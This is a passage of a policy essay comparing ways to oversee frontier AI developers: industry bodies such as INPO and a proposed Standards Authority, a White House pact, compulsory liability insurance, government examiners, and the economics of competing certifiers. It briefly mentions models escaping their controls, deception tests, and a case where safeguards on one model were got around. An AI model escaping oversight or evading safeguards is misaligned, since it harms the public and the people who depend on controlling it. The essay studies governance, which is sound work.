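The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO depends on the NRC. INPO criticized the plant's management for years, but the utility made no serious changes until the NRC acted. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room and ordered the plant to close. INPO's president then sent the utility's board a severe criticism of its management, and the company's top executives left.

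Reactors did become more reliable. The average American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO's contribution is unknown, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period and utilities also lose money whenever a reactor stops. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant while the hole was growing.

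The chemical industry tried something similar with fewer sanctions. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies also feared that one company's disaster would bring regulation on them all. The next year, the Canadian industry association started Responsible Care, a program of shared safety and environmental principles, and its American counterpart adopted the program in 1988. But the American program at first had no outside inspections and did not expel companies that ignored the principles. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members had reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies, which suggests that a shared fear of disaster isn't enough on its own to make such a program work.

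INPO would be harder to copy in AI because frontier developers compete for the same customers and engineers. In 1979 most nuclear utilities had a regional monopoly, so one could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers. An AI company that shares a detailed account of how a model escaped its safeguards may also show competitors how it trained the model.

### From Hassabis's essay to the Standards Authority

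Hassabis's essay, published on July 14, 2026, proposes a body overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and models from startups and universities that fell below the threshold would be exempt. Developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test these models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards.

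The companies would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. Submission would be voluntary until the tests were shown to work. After that, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if necessary.

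The idea quickly won support. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, as did the company's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Even David Sacks, a Trump adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei roughly agreed that outsiders should test models before release and that there should be a single American-led system able to limit access to the most dangerous ones.

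Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the safety nonprofit LawZero, objected that the plan needed a clear path from voluntary to compulsory testing. In the electricity industry, that step took 39 years. The industry set up a voluntary reliability council in 1968, after a large blackout, but the council's standards became legally enforceable only in 2007, four years after another blackout cut power to some 50 million people.

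Within days of the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for such a body, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The SEC would oversee it. Kahn says the SEC was chosen because only it has explicit legal authority to supervise self-regulatory organizations, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises one for futures traders, and the federal energy regulator supervises one for the electricity industry. The SEC's authority covers brokers and exchanges, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before the SEC could make AI developers join such a body.

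The plan then lost its government supervisor when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the companies had been talking before Amodei publicly called on September 12 for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

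The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, its standards would cover how companies test models before release, how they report safety incidents, and how outside auditors qualify for certification. Setting auditors' qualifications would make it partly an accreditor, like OSHA in product safety, rather than the only tester. The companies had considered several well-known people for chief executive, but no details of its enforcement powers had emerged.

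No public report of a launch had appeared by early December 2026. The White House's AI task force was still considering an industry self-regulatory organization as one option, so the Standards Authority might yet come under government supervision.

The table compares the two older bodies with the two proposals.

| | FINRA | INPO | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
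|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law | Voluntary, but the insurer requires it | Voluntary testing at first, then compulsory | Voluntary |
| Main source of money | Member firms | Member utilities | The AI industry | Not announced |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from the business | A poor grade, which can raise premiums | No release in the United States, once testing is compulsory | Not announced |
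| Government's role | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | The NRC can close a plant | Federal oversight and help with testing | None |

On these points the Standards Authority looks more like the early Responsible Care program than like either of its supposed models.

### The Joint Commitment and its audit clause

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a short voluntary pact. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It also goes by the name White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

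- Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

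The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which is the work the Standards Authority would do. The pact mentions that laws or regulations may eventually follow. It has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies' acceptance of responsibility for safety.

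The audit clause leaves most of the important choices to the company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the pact doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that excludes the largest risks, and still claim to have kept its promise. These gaps are real, although Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications.

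The December 31 deadline for hiring auditors makes it easier to see whether a company has an auditor, but not whether that auditor is any good. The most useful thing a Standards Authority could do in its first year is probably to decide who may call themselves an auditor and what auditors must examine.

### Capture and the board

FINRA limits its members' influence by giving public representatives more seats on its board than the industry has. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that this protection can weaken as the public members' interests change. It proposes that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that only funders outside the industry pay for writing the standards that define a "safe" model.

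An AI body would be easier to capture than FINRA because it would have so few members. FINRA loses little in fees when it expels one of its 3,200 firms, but the Standards Authority might lose a third of its income and much of its claim to speak for the industry if it expelled one of its three founders. Many of its experts would also come from those companies and might hope to return.

### Rivals, absent companies and antitrust

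The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Cohere competes with the three companies, but his worry has a precedent in safety standards. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the National Electrical Code and vote against allowing plastic conduit. Their side won by four votes. A maker of plastic conduit sued under antitrust law, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in its favor.

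An AI standard could do the same thing less visibly. Requiring every developer to run a month of expensive tests would be a small cost to Google but a large one to Cohere. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would protect small companies only until they built a model good enough to compete.

Antitrust law is also a problem for the companies themselves. The law usually lets competitors agree on technical standards, but a court might see an agreement to slow down development as an agreement to restrict output. Courts have sometimes held that the SEC's supervision shields financial firms from antitrust suits. The Standards Authority would have no government supervisor and couldn't use that defense, so it would be on weaker legal ground than the body Hassabis originally proposed if it tried to coordinate a slowdown.

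Companies that stay out are the opposite problem. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the body. Meta later signed the Joint Commitment. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which nearly equaled the best American models. A voluntary American body has no authority over Moonshot. A compulsory one could keep Moonshot's models off the US market, but Kahn notes that it still wouldn't cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military. Every absent company also weakens the argument from shared motives, because members would bear the cost of strict tests and could still suffer from a disaster that an outsider caused.

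### No second opinion

If a single body overlooks a danger, every model it certifies may have that danger, much as one wrong assumption about mortgage defaults affected grades throughout a rating agency. Competing certifiers can also make the same mistake, as the rating agencies did, but one of them might disagree.

Concentration also creates a security risk. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It would have to guard findings that were themselves national security secrets, which FINRA has never had to do, and it couldn't publish all of its evidence for others to check.

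The Standards Authority's plan to certify outside auditors could weaken this objection. Several auditors working to one standard, like OSHA's laboratories, could catch one another's careless tests, but not a flaw in the standard. Somebody outside the body would need access to the models and permission to run different tests to find such a flaw. Developers now grant this access at their discretion, one release at a time and under nondisclosure agreements. A single industry body would be safer if government evaluators had a legal right to repeat its work.

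## The case for certifiers answerable to insurers or to government

Licensed certifiers and an industry body would both depend on money from the developers they judge. Two other kinds of proposal try to reduce that dependence. Gabriel Weil would have insurers, who lose money when a developer causes harm, check developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would start with government examiners.

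### Weil's argument for compulsory insurance

Weil proposed in July 2026 that the law require frontier developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. A developer that carelessly harms other people may have to compensate them, but it can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" against losses beyond that point. The company has too little reason to prevent such losses and hardly any reason to insure against them, since the insurance would mainly benefit its victims.

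The insurer then has to set a price high enough to cover claims but low enough that the developer doesn't go to another insurer, so it needs to know how dangerous the developer's work is. Weil expects it to hire the same specialists a licensed certifier would hire, or to pay an independent firm for an evaluation. That firm would work for the insurer, which wants an accurate answer.

The premium would depend on what an insurer can observe before any accident, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer deploys its models. Insurers would charge extra where they couldn't judge the risk, so a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to inspect. Policies would normally last a year and cover the whole company, but a major change, such as a new frontier training run, would prompt a new assessment. The insurer could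 also require the developer to fix a problem in order to stay covered.

Government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, which insurance regulators already know how to do. It would not have to judge which models are safe. Weil thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to add the requirement.

Weil's plan keeps the client-pays model, because the developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but a lenient insurer would have to pay for its own mistakes.

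The insurance plan works only if courts hold developers responsible for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025) argued this in comments to a California working group, which had suggested that insurance could work without liability. An insurer pays only what its client owes, so if the victims of a rogue model can't show that the developer is legally responsible, the insurer loses no money by ignoring the danger. The legal protection that Dean Ball proposed for certified developers would likewise weaken an insurer's reason to inspect them.

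### How a premium rewards a safety measure

Suppose a small frontier developer has $200 million to lose. Each year there is a 2% chance that one of its models escapes its controls and does $1 billion of damage to other companies. Better containment would halve that chance and cost $6 million a year.

| Yearly amount | Without better containment | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage to others | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
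| Expected liability of an uninsured developer | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Premium for $1 billion of cover, including 25% for the insurer's costs and profit | $25 million | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |

The containment costs $6 million and prevents more damage than that, but an uninsured developer would save only $2 million by buying it. With compulsory insurance, the developer would save $12.5 million, so it would buy the containment.

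This works only if the insurer notices the containment and believes it works. If the insurer charged every developer the same, insurance would make things worse, because the developer would no longer risk even its own $200 million. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers reduce it by inspecting clients and making them pay part of each loss.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews when insurers' inspections reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it. Some of the best evidence comes from the economist Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas producers in Texas. After the state began requiring them to have financial cover for environmental damage, small producers with poor records cut their output or left the industry, and environmental harm fell sharply. But Trout also cites cases in which insurers underpriced risks to gain market share, or encouraged clients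 to tick boxes and hide information.

### Boilers, cars and nuclear reactors

Steam boilers are the clearest case of inspection by a company that pays for its inspectors' errors. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after exploding boilers destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,000 people. Its inspectors regularly examined the boilers it insured. American boilers exploded often enough to give inspectors plenty to learn from, and inspectors could look inside a boiler for corrosion.

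But owners could go without insurance, and inspectors could miss hidden cracks. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote compulsory rules for boilers, and engineers developed a national code that many states adopted. States now commonly require inspections and let qualified insurance inspectors carry them out. This history supports Weil on who should inspect, but the standards came to depend on law as well as on insurers' interests.

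Auto insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959. Weil likes this example because the institute rates how well cars avoid pedestrians, who did not buy the car. Manufacturers don't choose the institute as their tester or pay for its work, and it usually buys its test cars from dealers. In 2012 it introduced a crash test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars tested earned one of the top two ratings, and manufacturers began to strengthen their designs.

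Four years later, the institute ran the same crash test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating. Some manufacturers had evidently concentrated on the side they expected the institute to test. The institute then added a passenger-side rating. Insurers had a reason to fund the extra work because they pay for injuries on both sides of the car.

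The institute is a weaker precedent for Weil's plan than it appears. Drivers buy the insurance, and manufacturers respond mainly to publicity and car buyers. Car insurers also see millions of claims a year, so they soon learn whether highly rated cars are safer, but there is no comparable record for frontier AI.

Nuclear power had no record of commercial accidents when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Weil cites the insurance pools of that time as evidence that insurers can price a new danger. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the same law as evidence that the private market would not cover reactors by itself. Both accounts are partly right, because insurers together offered $60 million of cover per reactor, a very large amount at the time, and the government added $500 million.

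Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a charge on the industry. Each site now has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners can owe up to about $166 million per reactor, bringing total coverage to roughly $16 billion. This gives owners a financial stake in each other's safety.

After Three Mile Island, the pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They could evidently pay for a serious accident, but it is harder to show that they made reactors safer, because the NRC's rules and INPO's inspections changed too. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan cost roughly ten times the $16 billion that the American system could provide.

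Mortgage securities are a worse precedent for insurers. Before 2007, AIG and specialist bond insurers such as Ambac guaranteed AAA slices of CDOs. They charged little because they thought losses extremely unlikely. The US government eventually committed up to $182 billion to rescue AIG, and Ambac went bankrupt. These companies had far more to lose than the rating agencies did, but they underestimated the risk in much the same way.

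### Losses above the policy limit

An insurer has no financial stake in damage beyond the most it has promised to pay. Suppose the small developer also has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. A safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $500 million of expected damage annually. But the insurer can lose only $1 billion, so the safeguard lowers its expected payment by just $500,000. The premium would fall by about $625,000, far too little to persuade the developer to spend $50 million.

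Weil concedes that for tail risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no private insurer could cover a loss of that size. Weil would therefore keep public oversight of these risks and add several measures:

- Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.
- All frontier developers would share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, much as reactor owners do.
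- The government would help pay for extreme losses, as it does for terrorism under a program with a $100 billion yearly cap.
- Courts would award punitive damages after near misses. If an accident did little harm but had a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage, the court could add $1 billion.

Government money would help victims, but it would give an insurer no extra reason to inspect. Punitive damages for a smaller accident could affect a developer before a catastrophe happens, although a court would have to estimate how close the accident came to being catastrophic. Some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so developers there would have to pay them themselves.

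Weil's main reply is that many precautions, such as tighter security, better containment and closer monitoring, reduce the risk of both ordinary losses and catastrophes. Weil points to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which involved the kind of containment failures that could also lead to something much worse.

This is convincing for containment, but less so for a danger that only occurs on a large scale. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon might produce no insurance claims until the first attack.

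*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for losses that ordinary insurance can't cover. Investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They would presumably demand more interest from a developer they thought careless. The bonds would bring in new money, but all existing catastrophe bonds together amount to well under 1% of what COVID-19 cost.

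Trout would limit the insurance requirement to catastrophic risks and encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it insures. A single insurer could not lose clients to a more lenient rival, and it could pay for safety research that helps every developer. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that covers only its owner's risks. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) makes a similar proposal, in which members of the mutual would also review each other's incidents.

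A mutual would have the same few powerful members as the Standards Authority, but those members would lose money if they tolerated a careless one. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which Dattani co-founded. The company sells certification linked to insurance, so it could benefit if lawmakers took up the idea.

### What insurers cover now

Many ordinary business policies have covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) says this is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category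 that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a business's products and completed work.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. An insurer may still choose not to use an approved exclusion, and AIG says it has no current plans to. Some of the wording is very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley, for example, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". British practice is more mixed, and Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some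 insurers there are explicitly writing AI cover into their policies.

Insurers worry most about losses that happen together. One fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of their clients at once. Adding more clients doesn't remove this shared risk, just as adding more mortgages to a pool didn't protect it from a nationwide fall in house prices. Insurers also can't easily see which models their clients use or how carefully they use them.

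CSIS and Weil disagree about how to solve the second problem. CSIS wants the government to license IVOs and collect data on AI incidents, so that insurers have a reliable basis for their prices. Weil expects insurers to buy the evaluations they need once the law requires cover. Cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt that this would happen quickly. According to CSIS, that market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify clients' security.

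The cover available to frontier developers is also small. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, and specialist AI policies for other businesses are usually capped at $25 million to $50 million. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. In its IPO prospectus, the company warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

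These figures weaken the case for compulsory insurance at the largest developers. They can already pay for losses as large as those insurers now cover, so liability alone gives them a reason to prevent those losses. Insurance would change the incentives of smaller developers more. Weil expects a legal requirement to create cover that developers won't buy voluntarily, but even in well-established lines of insurance a large company can buy only several billion dollars of cover. For the largest developers, the main benefit would probably be regular inspection by an insurer that loses money if it misjudges the risk.

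### AIUC-1

The closest thing to insurer-backed certification of AI today is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). AIUC, the startup behind it, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including an Anthropic co-founder, according to Fortune (2025). The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and data privacy.

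AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman, an auditing company, collects other evidence. A certified company can also get insurance for its agents. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* describes how ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, obtained both the certificate and the insurance. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, said leading insurers were confident enough in the certificate to offer cover based on it.

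AIUC therefore has some of UL's original connection to insurers, but it seems to have less to lose from a mistake than the fire insurers did. It earns money when businesses want its certificate, and other insurers carry at least part of the risk. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* argues that the certificate's weight will depend on the standard's structure, governance and market acceptance. A comparison of insurance claims for certified and uncertified agents would be the most useful evidence, but none is publicly available.

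### Government examiners first, private certifiers later

ARI thinks government has to begin the work because no established market of independent AI certifiers exists. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also objects that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years.

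The plan in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework on five subjects: weapons (such as biological and nuclear), cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The government would set minimum standards for these frameworks. It could change the technical requirements but could never reduce the level of safety.

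Examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the standards. Only the government could judge whether the framework meets the standards, whereas the FRONTIER Act would leave that to an IVO. Private certifiers could help check whether developers follow their frameworks, one subject at a time, once the regulator found that there were enough competent certifiers.

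| Phase | Who examines the developer on each subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Government examiners |
| 2 | Government examiners and an accredited certifier chosen by the developer |
| 3 | An accredited certifier chosen by the developer and another assigned by the government |

The government would carry out some examinations even in the third phase, to maintain its skills and check the certifiers' work. A marked disagreement between two examiners would lead to a review. ARI expects that if private certifiers are needed, it will be because of the amount of work rather than because the government lacks competence.

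Under ARI's plan, developers would pay certifiers through a fund that the regulator administers. The plan also limits how much of a certifier's revenue can come from one developer, requires certifiers and government teams to rotate, and restricts moves between examiners and the companies they examine. Passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits, so liability insurance could work alongside the plan.

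### Federal testing and Amodei's outline

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests models that developers submit voluntarily. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers making these tests compulsory and blocking the release of any model that fails. CAISI could use classified intelligence more easily than a private company could, and it would be clear who had made the decision.

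Sexton would also accept licensed IVOs but objects that the FRONTIER Act leaves nobody, in government or outside it, with a duty to clear a model before release.

Anthropic's chief executive made a more far-reaching proposal on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The legislation he outlines would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI advances. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The government could block a model's internal training or use as well as its release.

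The evaluators inside companies would have nearly the same access as employees. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares them to bank examiners who work on site, and notes that Amodei doesn't want compliance to protect companies from liability. In June, Anthropic had asked for much less in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, only that each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports.

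Amodei argues that voluntary rules are insufficient because a single company that ignores them could endanger the public. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators and delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic might also gain if the rules were harder for its competitors to meet. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

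The outline leaves open whether the testers would be government employees or licensed companies. It could be combined with either ARI's examiners or the FRONTIER Act's IVOs.

### Expertise and pay

CAISI has a budget of $15 million. If each examiner cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 37 people and leave nothing for computing. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, enough for 250 people at that cost. Most federal specialists can't earn much more than $200,000 in salary, far less than leading AI companies pay.

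Government would still need experts to license private certifiers, and Weil adds that a government with enough experts would have little reason to outsource the work. ARI proposes building this expertise with dedicated funding and perhaps the special pay rules of a national laboratory. There are precedents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, charges banks fees and sets its own pay. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

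The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster than creating a private assessment industry, and more independent.

### Speed

Developers release new frontier models every few months, while Sexton notes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. A deadline for the examiners would prevent long delays, but the law would also have to specify what happens when they miss it. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes a proposal that would let a developer release its model if CAISI didn't finish in time. An understaffed agency would hardly restrain anyone under that rule, but it could hold up the whole industry if developers had to wait for it to finish.

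Examiners inside the company could save time by starting while the model was still in training. They would have to repeat some tests on the finished model, but they would already know the company's systems.

### Political pressure

On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and reported it to officials who had not taken part in earlier safety tests. Sexton says that the order didn't follow a systematic evaluation, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but faced no such order. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

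Sexton thinks private certifiers might be harder for the White House to influence. But under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce would still decide whether to suspend a model, so they would offer only limited protection against that influence. ARI would allow only senior officials in named offices to issue an emergency order, using criteria set by law. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

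These limits protect developers from an arbitrary ban better than they protect the public from an arbitrary approval. An administration that wanted American companies to stay ahead of China could press its examiners to be lenient. ARI's ban on lowering safety levels would make it harder to loosen the standards themselves, and in the later phases a second examiner might disagree with a lenient decision.

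Examiners may also find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had been too slow to make the bank act. Yet they did not depend on the bank for business.

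## Does competition among certifiers lower standards?

### Shopping by arithmetic

When certifiers compete, a developer that fails with one can try another. Suppose each of five certifiers wrongly passes an unsafe product 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five reject the product is 0.9^5, or about 59%. A developer willing to try all five would therefore get an unsafe product certified about 41% of the time, even if every certifier is honest.

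The effect on buyers depends on what they know about the failed attempts. Suppose half of all products are safe and each certifier passes 90% of the safe ones.

| What the buyer knows | Chance that the product is safe |
|---|---|
| The only certifier passed it | 90% |
| Somebody passed it, but the developer may be hiding up to four failures | 71% |
| One certifier failed it, then another passed it | 50% |
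| Four certifiers failed it, then the fifth passed it | 0.1% |
| All five passed it | 99.998% |

The mark is much less reliable when developers can hide failed attempts. If they must disclose every attempt, though, having five certifiers is better than having one. A regulator that required passes from at least three of the five would let through fewer than 1% of unsafe products, compared with 10% under a single certifier.

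Disclosure works less well when certifiers differ in strictness. A developer that knows which certifier is lenient will go there first and have no failures to report. It can also sound out certifiers before formally applying. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, admitted in 2008 that there was a lot of rating shopping, and that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

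Certifiers' independence from one another also matters. If five certifiers all use the same flawed test, a developer gains nothing by shopping among them, but passing all five provides no more evidence than passing one.

### What a monopoly would choose to reveal

Sellers can't shop around when there is only one certifier, but that certifier may not tell buyers much. Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, evenly spread, and only the seller knows what each is worth. A certifier that could test for free and published every product's exact value would earn most by charging $25. Sellers of products worth less than $50 wouldn't pay, and buyers would value uncertified products at $25, their average. Only half the sellers would use the certifier, so it would earn an average of $12.50 per product on the market.

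The certifier could earn far more by certifying every product without revealing anything about its quality. Buyers would then value a certified product at $50, the average value of all products. If they also assumed that any uncertified product was worthless, every seller would pay nearly $50 for a certificate.

Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) analyzes the general case. In a range of settings, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum standard, and still captures much of the gain from trade. Competition can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a second certifier could offer to publish exact values, and sellers of products worth more than $50 would gain by switching. The average value of the remaining products would fall, so sellers of the best remaining products would want to switch too,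 and so on down the scale.

Lizzeri took product quality as given and assumed that the certifier kept to its announced rule. When producers can choose how good to make their products, a certifier has to reveal something, or producers would have no reason to improve them. Lizzeri and Gian Luigi Albano found in *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* that a monopoly certifier would still give buyers only noisy signals in this case. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, let the seller's cost of giving up the good depend on its quality. In their model, the profit-maximizing certifier ensures that only some sellers learn the quality of their goods, and disclosure is again partial.

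Field experiments by the economist John List give some support to Lizzeri's prediction. He studied the grading of collectible sports cards, a market that began with one certifier and later gained others. According to the abstract, reprinted in the University of Chicago's student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon, the monopolist credibly separated bad items from the rest, but certification did not clearly produce information that was new to everyone in the market until competitors arrived.

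A regulator may want a safety certifier to confirm only that products meet a minimum standard. UL's mark shows just that a product passed, and an electrician doesn't need to know by how much a breaker passed. But a profit-seeking monopoly would set the minimum at the level that earned it the most, which might not be the level the public would want.

### Why honesty may need high fees

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz 2004) drops the assumption that certifiers are honest and reaches a conclusion more favorable to monopoly. In the example with the $25 fee, a worthless product sells for $25 uncertified and would sell for $100 with a false top grade, so its seller would pay a bribe of up to $75. An honest certifier earns $12.50 per product on average. If one product comes to market in each period, the maximum bribe equals six periods of honest profit.

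Strausz supposes that buyers discover a false certificate after using the product and never trust that certifier again. Let *p* be the fee and *c* the cost of a test, both as fractions of the value of the best product. Let *λ* be the share of a bribe that actually benefits the certifier, and *δ* the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. The certifier stays honest if

*δ*/(1 − *δ*) × (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) ≥ *λ*(1 − *p*)

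The left side is the value of the future profit a dishonest certifier would lose, and the right side is the largest bribe. If five certifiers share the market equally at the same fee, each has a fifth as much future profit to lose, but the largest bribe is unchanged, so it is now worth 30 periods of each certifier's honest profit instead of six.

High fees help keep certifiers honest because they make staying in business more valuable. Strausz finds that the fee that best protects honesty, about $29 in the example, is even higher than the fee a monopoly would otherwise choose. Price competition tends to leave a single certifier, because only a certifier with the whole market can stay honest at the lowest fee.

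Two of Strausz's assumptions limit what this implies for AI. The first is that each producer uses at most one certifier, so the model leaves out shopping. The second is that buyers detect every false certificate, but a dangerous AI model might cause no visible harm for years. If nobody discovers the false certificate, a monopoly certifier loses no future profit by taking the bribe, so it has no more reason to refuse than a certifier with competitors.

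*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that vague certificates can also help keep certifiers honest. Nobody has reason to bribe a certifier for a certificate that reveals nothing, so Lizzeri's monopoly certifier would have little trouble staying honest. The paper finds that deliberately noisy grades can sometimes keep a certifier credible and encourage producers to invest more in quality than they would under full disclosure.

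### Shopping among honest raters

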